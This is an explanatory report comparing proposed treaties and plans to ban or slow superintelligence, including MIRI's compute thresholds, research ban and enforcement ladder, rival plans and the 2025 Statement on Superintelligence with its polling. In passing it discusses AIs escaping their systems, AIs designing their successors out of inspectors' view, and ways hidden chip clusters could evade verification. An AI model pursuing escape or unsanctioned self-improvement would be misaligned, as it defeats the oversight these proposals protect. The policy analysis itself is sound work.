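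The bottom row of the table shows another risk, which the drafters knowingly accept. A government that expelled the inspectors from a declared data center with 100,000 chips could exceed the Strict Threshold within hours. If the treaty required dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to break it might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because the drafters are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

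### Why limit computation, and why so low?

The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that. Developers do have a well-established way, called "scaling laws", to estimate from several small models how much better a larger one will be at predicting text it hasn't seen. MIRI gives two reasons why this doesn't help a treaty negotiator. Nobody knows what score on text prediction corresponds to the ability to, say, automate AI research. The estimates also hold only if training methods and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly.

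A treaty that actually stopped research would remove the second problem, and MIRI suggests that solid predictions might then become possible. Article XIII would help by allowing the Technical Body to test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. Computation might therefore be needed as a trigger only until forecasting improves.

The level is well below the compute used for many recent models. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. According to MIRI, it takes a quarter of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and a fifth of what OpenAI used for its open model gpt-oss-120B. Neither was the largest model of its time. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

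MIRI doesn't claim that these models are dangerous in the relevant sense. It argues that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. It also describes its numbers as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty takes effect, and that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough with any methods researchers develop illegally afterward.

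The low level also allows for delay, since MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what had previously taken between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24. The upper figure is well above the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. A limit that looks drastic when drafted could therefore, by the time it took effect, permit models better than the ones it was meant to stay below. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest an even faster trend.

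Arms control treaties have set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships. But governments can't scrap a model whose parameters are on thousands of private computers, so older, larger models would remain in use while new ones had to be smaller.

Readers of MIRI's post raised two objections. One was that politicians may dismiss MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP as extreme, because the European Union's AI Act starts to presume "systemic risk" at 10^25 and California's SB 53, a state law on AI safety, defines a frontier model at 10^26. The reader who raised this supposed that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis, and the reply on MIRI's behalf agreed. MIRI's limit is also stricter in its effect, because it ends the project, while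 the European and Californian thresholds bring extra duties for the developer.

The other reader thought it possible that someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in just over a day. No government could enforce a limit at that level, so the reader would prefer a plan that doesn't depend on one. MIRI can't rule this out, because it has said that no one knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If the reader is right, someone could build superintelligence while staying a hundred times below the Monitored Threshold, and the only protection would be that nobody had discovered how.

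### The ban on research

Article VIII is supposed to keep people from discovering how. It restricts four kinds of work:

- Training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed.
- Methods of training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of evading the FLOP limits in other ways.
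- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the Technical Body would label each restricted project either Banned or Controlled, meaning that officials would monitor it. Member governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or let anyone in their territory do it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue banned work would risk arrest.

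MIRI calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defends it because AI improves through both greater computation and better methods, and limiting only one lets the other continue. Gradual improvements in methods would shrink the cluster needed to build dangerous AI each year, until ordinary computers became a concern. Sudden improvement would be worse because there might be no warning. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, 16 unmonitored chips could do in about 100 days what would previously have taken them two years. The third danger is an approach to AI that hardly needs specialized chips, which would make counting them useless.

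Article VIII does not say how large a change counts as "significantly" or "dramatically", so as a trigger it has the vagueness that numerical limits are meant to avoid. A company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a method that cuts training costs by 30 percent is banned. The draft does at least provide a body to settle the question, since the same division would interpret the categories and answer researchers' queries, whereas MAIM leaves the equivalent judgment to whichever rival is most alarmed.

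Inspectors who found a method in a training run's code that was not on the list of approved techniques would have evidence that someone had done restricted research. But they would see code only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and researchers can test many ideas in smaller experiments. Below that level, enforcement would depend mostly on interviews with researchers, auditors placed in high-risk organizations, and whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

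The drafters acknowledge that a government could misuse its power to track researchers and monitor training for authoritarian ends. They think an unregulated race poses a greater risk of authoritarianism, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have more power than any state has now. American courts might also object to the research ban on First Amendment grounds. The drafters' main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Whether that rule is constitutional is still unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. A ban on teaching machine-learning methods would raise the same issue for many more people.

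The research ban also has to cover what Hendrycks considers a red line, because the draft does not cap inference. Thousands of existing AIs could work on designing their successors without breaking any limit on computation, provided they trained nothing large. Article VIII would still apply, since it covers restricted research by "any entity", but inspectors would have to determine what the AIs were working on. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. It also says that an AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference, which would be more invasive, and that monitoring gets harder the longer governments wait.

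### From a broken limit to an attack

Under Article XII, a member state may take "protective actions" against any country or group, inside or outside the agreement, only if it has credible evidence of activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty. An aim is difficult to prove, because a company that has just run an enormous training job can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted a better coding assistant.

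Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is seeking superintelligence, which removes that defense. Some drug laws similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a certain weight is a dealer, so the prosecutor only has to prove the weight. Under Article II, a state that wanted to act would need credible evidence of the computation but none of motive.

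Read literally, the presumption is very broad. The limits in Article IV include the duty to report runs above 10^22 FLOP, so a university lab that let a 16-chip training run continue into an eighth day without reporting it would be presumed to be seeking superintelligence. The draft provides no way to rebut the presumption and has no equivalent of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's "whoops" clause for small accidental breaches. The lab's main protection would be Article XII's requirement that protective actions be necessary and proportionate.

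In another way, the presumption is too narrow. It doesn't cover hidden chip clusters or banned research, so a state responding to either would have to show the aim by other means. The clause gives the most legal help with the violation that is harder to see from outside, since a foreign government is more likely to spot a building full of undeclared chips than to learn how many operations they have performed.

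Force is supposed to be a last resort under the draft agreement. Under Article XI, a government with a complaint notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but this process is meant to be quick enough that states will wait for the result. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Except in an emergency, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come before any attack. After that, a state can sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action.

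These are largely the methods on the MAIM ladder, but the draft attaches conditions to them. As soon as security permits, the attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The target would therefore eventually get an explanation, unlike a developer covertly sabotaged under MAIM. The attacking state may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the requirements, and the Executive Council reviews each attack afterward.

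However, the promise not to retaliate binds only members, and the states most likely to be attacked may be outside the agreement. MIRI hopes to keep the number of non-members small by offering members access to supervised chips and barring AI services from countries that stay out. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its clusters during that time, and remain subject to Article XII.

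### Who can change the numbers?

The Technical Body's Director-General could immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Suppose a new method cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold, and the Director-General responded by lowering the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that inspectors had approved the week before would now be over the limit. The developer's government would presumably have to halt and report it, as Article IV requires whenever a government discovers a run above the thresholds. After 30 days, either Washington or Beijing could restore the old limit by refusing the change, even though the method would still exist.

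This power makes the limits somewhat less predictable but lets them change quickly. A red line works best if everyone knows where it is, and one that can move overnight is harder to respect. But a fixed number would lose its meaning as methods improved, and two rival governments could take longer to agree on a new one than a training run takes to finish.

An earlier MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same three training limits, the same 16-chip threshold (twice the size that the book calls clearly safe) and the same presumption about unauthorized runs. Its article on protective actions is nearly identical. The drafts differ mostly in who makes the decisions.

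| | Book-site draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a run above 10^22 FLOP | Automatic after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency extends its review | In writing, from both an American and a Chinese inspector |
| Training techniques | No approved list | Approved list only |
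| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority vote | Consent of both powers |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Majority vote | Consent of both powers |
| Restricted training research | Any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier AI | Significant gains toward superintelligence, or dramatic savings in computation |

The book-site draft assigns these tasks to an International Superintelligence Agency, modeled on the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. The later version is stricter about individual training runs, since silence no longer counts as consent and a single inspector can stop a project. But it is weaker against China and the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Each could veto a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, and could block a finding that it had broken the treaty or that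 one of its own attacks was unjustified. Continuous inspection of declared sites would go on, but a power that suspected the other of hiding a cluster would have to rely on its own intelligence and, in the end, on Article XII. The drafters added these vetoes because neither power is likely to join unless the terms suit its national interests, and no agreement would work without both.

The research ban changed in the opposite direction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that made them more capable or efficient, along with all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. That would stop much harmless work, but researchers would have little trouble telling what it covered. The November draft allows more research, but it adds the words "significantly" and "dramatically", which make its scope easier to dispute.

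The 2026 publications show little sign of further revision. MIRI's May summary repeats the three training limits, the 16-chip threshold and the 30-day emergency power. It leaves out the presumption clause and the list of approved techniques, but it also omits much else because it condenses more than fifty pages into a few. In July, the paper by Scher and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Its unchanged abstract still states that the plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". That sentence was eight months old by then, and at a threefold improvement each year, 10^24 FLOP could do about what 2 × 10^24 FLOP could when the drafters wrote it.

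## What limits do the other draft treaties and plans set, and why do they differ?

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI did. Since then, one author has suggested a limit a thousand times higher, and others have proposed banning particular kinds of AI behavior or research instead. All of them are trying to prevent roughly the same disaster.

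### Caps on training

Miotti and Wasil's draft has two thresholds. At 10^21 FLOP and above, governments would have to regulate AI developers, for example by requiring outside audits and information security. Above 10^24 FLOP, they would have to prohibit all AI systems, civilian or military. The lower threshold is low enough that a graduate student with one chip could come under the treaty, since an H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic reaches it in about 12 days.

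The ban covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, and the draft makes no exception for models that already exist. GPT-4 was already more than ten times over the limit when the two men wrote the draft, so OpenAI would have had to switch it off. Anyone who has a copy of DeepSeek-R1 today would also be in violation. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets people keep using old models.

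Miotti and Wasil count only 32-bit operations as FLOP, but developers commonly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Under a literal reading, a company that did all its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers would have performed no FLOP.

The draft also explicitly bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how little computation they use, but officials could confirm a violation only after it had happened.

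The draft gives few details about how members would respond. Members would rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run before it crosses the limit or immediately afterward. They would investigate credible threats and report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, so it could take effect without binding any country that trains large models.

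Members would meet at least once a year to review the upper limit. If methods improved threefold each year, the limit would become three times looser between yearly meetings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), an Existential Risk Observatory review of treaty proposals, cites a suggestion by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The same trend would loosen a limit by only about 20 percent in two months.

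The review's list of thresholds can also mislead, because the figures don't all mark the same kind of limit. It puts Miotti and Wasil at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* at 10^23, a proposal by Robert Trager and others at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25, a 10,000-fold range. Miotti and Wasil's figure is where regulation starts, and their ban comes at 10^24. Bilge's unconditional ban comes at 2.5 × 10^25, so the thresholds for these two bans differ by a factor of only 25.

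Between his two levels, Bilge would allow training only at an international laboratory, which would also research how to make AI safe. Another paper by Miotti and Wasil likewise reserves runs above 10^24 FLOP for a "Multinational AGI Consortium". But an international laboratory could also lose control of a run that is too dangerous for a company, and governments will ask why their own scientists can't do any run that is safe enough for the laboratory. Supporters can reply that a laboratory without competitors has time to be careful. That is a good reason to prefer it to a race, but it doesn't establish how large a run the laboratory can safely attempt.

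### Bans on what an AI does

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and two others, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions meant to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. ControlAI, the campaign group that produced it, has turned the plan's first phase into briefs for lawmakers.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Miotti's earlier treaty would have banned a run a tenth of that size. Cloud providers and data centers would need a second kind of license to operate at more than 10^17 FLOP per second, about the speed of 100 H100s. A data center running at exactly that speed would take more than three years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator would know about any data center that could reach the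 training threshold sooner, if its owner had applied for a license. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need a third kind, which would be approved automatically if they don't significantly improve the model's capabilities.

The main prohibitions apply to models of any size:

- AIs may not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- No one may develop or deploy an AI without a "safety case", a robust argument that it won't use dangerous capabilities.
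- AIs may not be able to escape from the systems they run on or, where the regulator considers it unsafe, to reach outside networks even with permission.
- AIs should not improve or develop other AIs.

An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. A regulator could respond to a violation by withdrawing the developer's licenses, deleting its AIs or prosecuting it. These are penalties against a company, and the brief doesn't say how one government should respond to another that ignores the rules.

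The last item is close to the MAIM trigger but would apply much earlier, because it doesn't require the research to be fully automated. As the brief words it, a programming assistant that found a faster way to train a model might already be illegal. The brief adds that the rule applies "particularly" to AIs "not directly written by humans", which describes neural networks, since training sets their parameters. This narrows the focus somewhat but doesn't exempt other AIs.

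The blogger starship006 argued in October 2024 that the safety conditions in *A Narrow Path* were burdensome and that the measures they require would be unpopular. A commenter on the plan thought the rule against AIs improving AIs would prevent few disasters that the other conditions wouldn't, and that a version strict enough to be useful would be too unpopular to pass. A reply on the plan's behalf asked whether the rule still seemed too onerous given the detailed policy in the first phase. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign to get these laws passed, still asks governments to prohibit automated AI research as a precursor to superintelligence.

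Better training methods don't weaken a ban on behavior. An AI that designs its successor breaks the rule whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^22. But inspectors can't measure behavior in advance the way they can count chips, and a model may first show a forbidden ability when it is already in use. ControlAI would therefore make companies demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it won't use forbidden capabilities. The trigger then becomes the absence of a convincing demonstration. The regulator can see whether a company has offered one, but has to judge whether it is convincing.

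### Caps on running

Most of the plans say little about how fast a finished model may run. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on both training and operation, to keep AI from becoming too powerful or too fast. An example in an appendix sets the caps at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running an AI.

The second limit, on computing speed, equals the speed of about 100,000 H100s. A developer training on that much hardware would reach the first limit, on total training compute, in about 116 days. Both limits are far higher than any in the other plans. The speed limit is a thousand times ControlAI's licensing threshold for data centers, and the training limit is a thousand times MIRI's.

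A limit on the computing speed used to run an AI could cover a project that MIRI's draft can restrict only through its research ban, in which thousands of existing AIs design their successors without any large training run. Suppose a company ran 10,000 copies of a model, the number in *Superintelligence Strategy*, on ten H100s each. Together the copies would use about 10^20 FLOP per second, right at the limit. If officials treated each copy as a separate AI, each would be 10,000 times below it. A cap on speed therefore needs a rule for adding copies together, just as a cap on training needs one for adding runs together.

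Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. *Keep the Future Human* describes a scheme in which a chip could be licensed for only a small amount of computation at a time, after which it would need new permission. Whoever controlled the licenses could turn a model off by withholding that permission. Chips could also limit how fast a model runs, or produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used to train it. Chips with these features could stop a run at a set limit without anyone having to detect a violation and decide on a response. Inspectors would still have to check chips that lack them.

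The American government would first ask companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips manufactured there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The chip condition would leave out most NVIDIA chips, because the company designs them in California but relies mostly on factories in Taiwan. The government would then encourage other countries with AI industries to adopt the same pause, and domestic licensing would follow within about a year. If other countries refused, the United States might lift its own pause, whereas under MIRI's draft they could face an attack.

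### Waiting for a finding of danger

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. Crossing the threshold would not itself stop development, but an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause it if the network found the risks unacceptable.

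A badly chosen threshold does less damage in a conditional treaty of this kind than under a cap. If it is too low, some models are audited unnecessarily, whereas a cap would prohibit harmless models. Setting it too high is still dangerous, because no one would examine a model below it. The main difficulty is instead reaching a reliable finding from the audit. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how to make tests of AI valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes to a test's wording can change the result considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

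Even a clear test result may not settle whether to pause. The review cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, an AI can answer hard biology questions without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests designing tests by working backward from evidence that would persuade politicians and the public to intervene, such as a randomized trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

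Most cases may fall between these two standards. Suppose auditors spend a month on a new model and can't tell whether it would help a novice make a dangerous virus. Righetti's approach would let the developer continue because the auditors have no case for a pause, while the ControlAI brief would make the developer stop because it has no safety case. If a conditional treaty didn't settle who bears the burden of proof, its members would be arguing about it during an emergency, when the model already existed.

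### Starting without Washington or Beijing

MIRI's agreement depends on the United States and China. A more recent proposal, from a team that had earlier modeled the geopolitics of AI, is for middle powers to begin without them. These are countries that can't compete in a race to superintelligence and have little influence over those that can. Their agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Rich countries alone would struggle to meet the population requirement, so the coalition would probably need India or several other populous countries.

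The agreement would set red lines in AI research and a response to crossing each one. A country that did increasingly dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system would face stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The team points to existing drafts for the inspection system, such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, which contain the limits on training and chips.

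The red lines are meant to work against countries that have not accepted any inspection. A coalition led by, say, Brazil and Germany couldn't count FLOP in an American data center, so it would have a hard time enforcing a training threshold. But it could observe that a country had refused to join. Unlike the MAIM ladder, the plan ties each response to an event. Members would act in unison, so their response would be predictable and the target would have no single country to punish for it. MIRI asks less of its members. According to its summary, they need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

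The plan works only if it starts early. Its designers accept that a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might endure even total economic isolation for a while for a chance at permanent victory. By then the coalition would have only its more extreme measures left to use against a nuclear power.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, from 2026, combines MAIM with thresholds that states agree on. A new international organization would gather most of the world's advanced computing into a few closely watched sites. AI research above a certain amount of computation could take place only there, and the threshold would fall as methods improved. The published summary gives no number. If a member misused the AIs or refused an inspection, the organization could cut off that member's access, first to the best models and eventually to computing in general.

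Besides the organization itself, about 30 percent of its members, voting together, could shut down computing infrastructure remotely, and in an extreme case a state could attack a facility by itself. MIRI's draft lets Washington and Beijing each block a finding against itself, but under this treaty a minority of members could stop either of them. That makes the threat more believable, but it also makes it much harder to persuade the two countries whose participation matters most to join.

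European states would pressure them until they joined, by announcing deliberately vague thresholds for intervention in advance. One example is AIs doing a substantial share of AI research outside a cooperative framework, which would come well before the full automation that MAIM treats as a red line. Another is a country not being open about how it uses its computing power. The strategy's author says he is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

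### Why the numbers differ

The table sets the plans beside two laws that also use compute thresholds.

| Plan or law | Training | Running | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Ban on using models above 10^24 FLOP | Any two states |
| Bilge, 2023 | International laboratory only above 10^23 FLOP; ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | – | – |
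| ControlAI's brief | License above 10^25 FLOP; some behaviors illegal at any size | License for data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s | National governments |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Ban above 10^27 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s | United States |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Audits above a compute threshold; pause if risks are unacceptable | – | Treaty members |
| Middle-power agreement | Red lines in AI research | – | States with 20% of world output and population |
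| Multi-Sovereign strategy, 2026 | Shared sites only, above an adjustable threshold | Monitoring at shared sites | European or other willing states |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | – | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Extra duties above 10^26 FLOP | – | In force |

Publication dates only partly explain these differences. The two bans at 10^24 FLOP come from 2023 and November 2025, and the ban at 10^27 was published between them. But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If methods become three times more efficient each year, MIRI's November 2025 limit is in effect nine times looser than the same limit was in 2023.

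Views about how much capability each FLOP provides matter more. The same threefold trend would close the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 in a little over six years. The Multi-Sovereign strategy assumes that progress is closer to tenfold a year once improvements made after training are included, which would close the gap in three years. So within three to six years, the strictest cap, if never revised, would permit models about as capable as those the loosest cap permits now. Nobody knows whether such models would be dangerous. If they would be, even the strictest cap would delay them by only a few years unless someone lowers it or research on better methods stops.

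The plans also differ in which AI systems they would allow. Miotti and Wasil would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence, so they need a low limit. Aguirre wants society to have powerful AI tools, so he sets high caps aimed mainly at superintelligence. He doesn't assume that systems below the caps are safe, and relies on other measures for them, including strict liability for developers whose AIs are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. ControlAI can likewise wait until 10^25 FLOP to require a license because its bans on behavior also apply to smaller models. A plan that relies only on a computation limit has to set it low enough to cover every system its authors consider dangerous.

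A plan's trigger depends on whose cooperation it assumes. To count FLOP, inspectors need access to buildings, code and records, which a government will give them only if it has agreed to or been forced to. Plans that expect the superpowers to cooperate can therefore set exact FLOP limits, while plans that start without the superpowers rely on red lines that are easier to announce than to measure.

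Unlike these bans, the European and Californian thresholds only impose extra duties. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP in Europe has to notify the European Commission, test its model for serious risks and report serious incidents. It may also argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, which MIRI's presumption doesn't allow. California requires large developers above 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

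A legislator choosing such a threshold mostly has to worry about burdening too many companies. A legislator who sets it too high can lower it after the next generation of models, and the European law already allows for revision. The people who drafted the bans don't think they would get a chance to correct that mistake, so most of them chose numbers that lawmakers would consider extreme.

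## What does the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence prohibit, and what would lift the ban?

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. It consists of a 30-word sentence under a short preamble and sets no numerical threshold. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

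### What the sentence forbids

The statement prohibits only the "development" of superintelligence, which could begin at several points. A company might hire researchers, buy chips, train a prototype and then train the full model. The statement doesn't specify which of these steps would break the ban, how officials would notice, who would decide or what would happen to the company. Of the five parts of a trigger, it includes only the last, which is when the ban lapses.

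The statement's preamble, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, comes closest to identifying who would violate the ban. It mentions that many leading AI companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade. If stating that goal violated the ban, those companies would already be in violation, and they could comply by removing the goal from their websites.

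The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so they are minimums, and a government could keep the ban even after they are met. Scientists must also agree that development *will* be safe, which is harder than agreeing that it can be. Suppose researchers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, but it doubled the cost of training. Scientists might all accept that a careful laboratory could use the method safely but doubt that a company in a race would pay for it, in which case the ban would stay under its literal wording.

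Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, reads it more mildly. In the press release by Hardin, he calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading, the trigger is a lack of proof of safety, much as in ControlAI's brief. That fits the first condition but not the second, because a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if the public didn't want it.

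### Who signed, and what they agree on

The institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. By June 2026 its website showed 134,015, after email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Fortune (2025) also named Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, as a signatory.

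The signatories agree on the ban but probably disagree about when, or whether, it should end. In the press release, Bengio describes what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treats the ban as a stage on the way to building it. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that people could by definition neither understand nor control a superintelligence. If he is right, the first condition for lifting the ban can never be met. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating such machines immoral as well as dangerous, so evidence of safety alone might not persuade him. All three can support a conditional ban, but the coalition would probably split if someone announced that the conditions had been met.

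### What the poll measured

The institute published a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette alongside the statement. The poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definition in the statement's preamble.

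The description was balanced in that it mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But it also told respondents that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which might have frightened some people into caution. The effect was probably small, because few respondents believed that superhuman AI would quickly follow expert-level AI.

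Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of respondents thought no one should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Together they make up the 64 percent in the institute's publicity. The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), describes this group as wanting "scientific agreement" on safety. Bryson Gillette and Transformer mention only confirmation and don't say who would give it. Some respondents may have been thinking of a government test.

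Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He based this on the 5 percent who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. But Bryson Gillette classes 16 percent as in favor of development under current conditions, so about 11 percent were content for companies to proceed through normal business processes. Another 16 percent were ambivalent. The 95 percent figure may fairly measure opposition to a race, but it greatly overstates support for a ban.

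The poll suggests that strong public buy-in is a long way off. If it meant support from two-thirds of adults, and the 30 percent who said "never" did not change their minds, advocates of superintelligence would need 67 of the remaining 70 percent. Teaching people about AI might not increase support. Among respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed development under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those who scored lowest. People who described themselves as experts, however, tended to be more supportive.

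Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In a March 2026 poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles from a coalition of campaign groups, 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, at least for now. Three months later, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation. The two results are compatible, because a person can support a temporary ban and still prefer safety measures to a permanent one. But a government that wrote the question could strongly influence whether a poll showed public buy-in. All of these polls surveyed only Americans, although an American superintelligence would also affect people in other countries.

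### Is a ban without an enforcer any use?

Critics of the statement object that no one could enforce it, or that enforcing it would take a central authority so powerful that it would itself be dangerous. The second objection is more serious, because someone would have to monitor large data centers in every country, decide which research counts as development, and later choose who may build a superintelligence once the ban ends. MIRI's draft, which Scher and colleagues present as one way to put the statement into practice, illustrates how much power this involves, since it requires chip registers, resident inspectors, restrictions on research and, in the last resort, military force.

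The statement was meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, according to its preamble, and not to serve as a statute. An opinion is common knowledge when people share it and each knows that the others do. A senator who privately favors a ban may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, and a long public list of names might persuade her to speak up. Including a compute limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, would have made the list much shorter, since people who agree on the aim would choose limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

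This defends the statement well, but it doesn't defend a ban. The signatories agreed to an aim, not to inspections, sanctions or airstrikes, and some would surely refuse to support a ban once they saw the details. Whoever turns the statement into law still has to answer the objection about central power.

### Calls to slow down

Several appeals in 2026 asked for a slower pace instead of a prohibition. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July, is about automated AI development, the activity that Hendrycks treats as a red line. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Popular video creators have backed the Team Human petition for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

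A ban's trigger is a level, such as an amount of computation or a forbidden ability, while a slowdown's trigger has to be a rate of progress. To enforce a slowdown, officials would have to know how much better each model was than the last and how much improvement to allow per year. A company could obey the limit every year and still end up with a superintelligence. Supporters of a slowdown can answer that its purpose is to give researchers time to learn how to control the next model. The letter's focus on automated development fits this purpose, since automation might make progress too fast for anyone to check.

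World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their talk of pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions". His institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which is one sentence long, is no more practical than the leaders' calls.

### Bills in Congress

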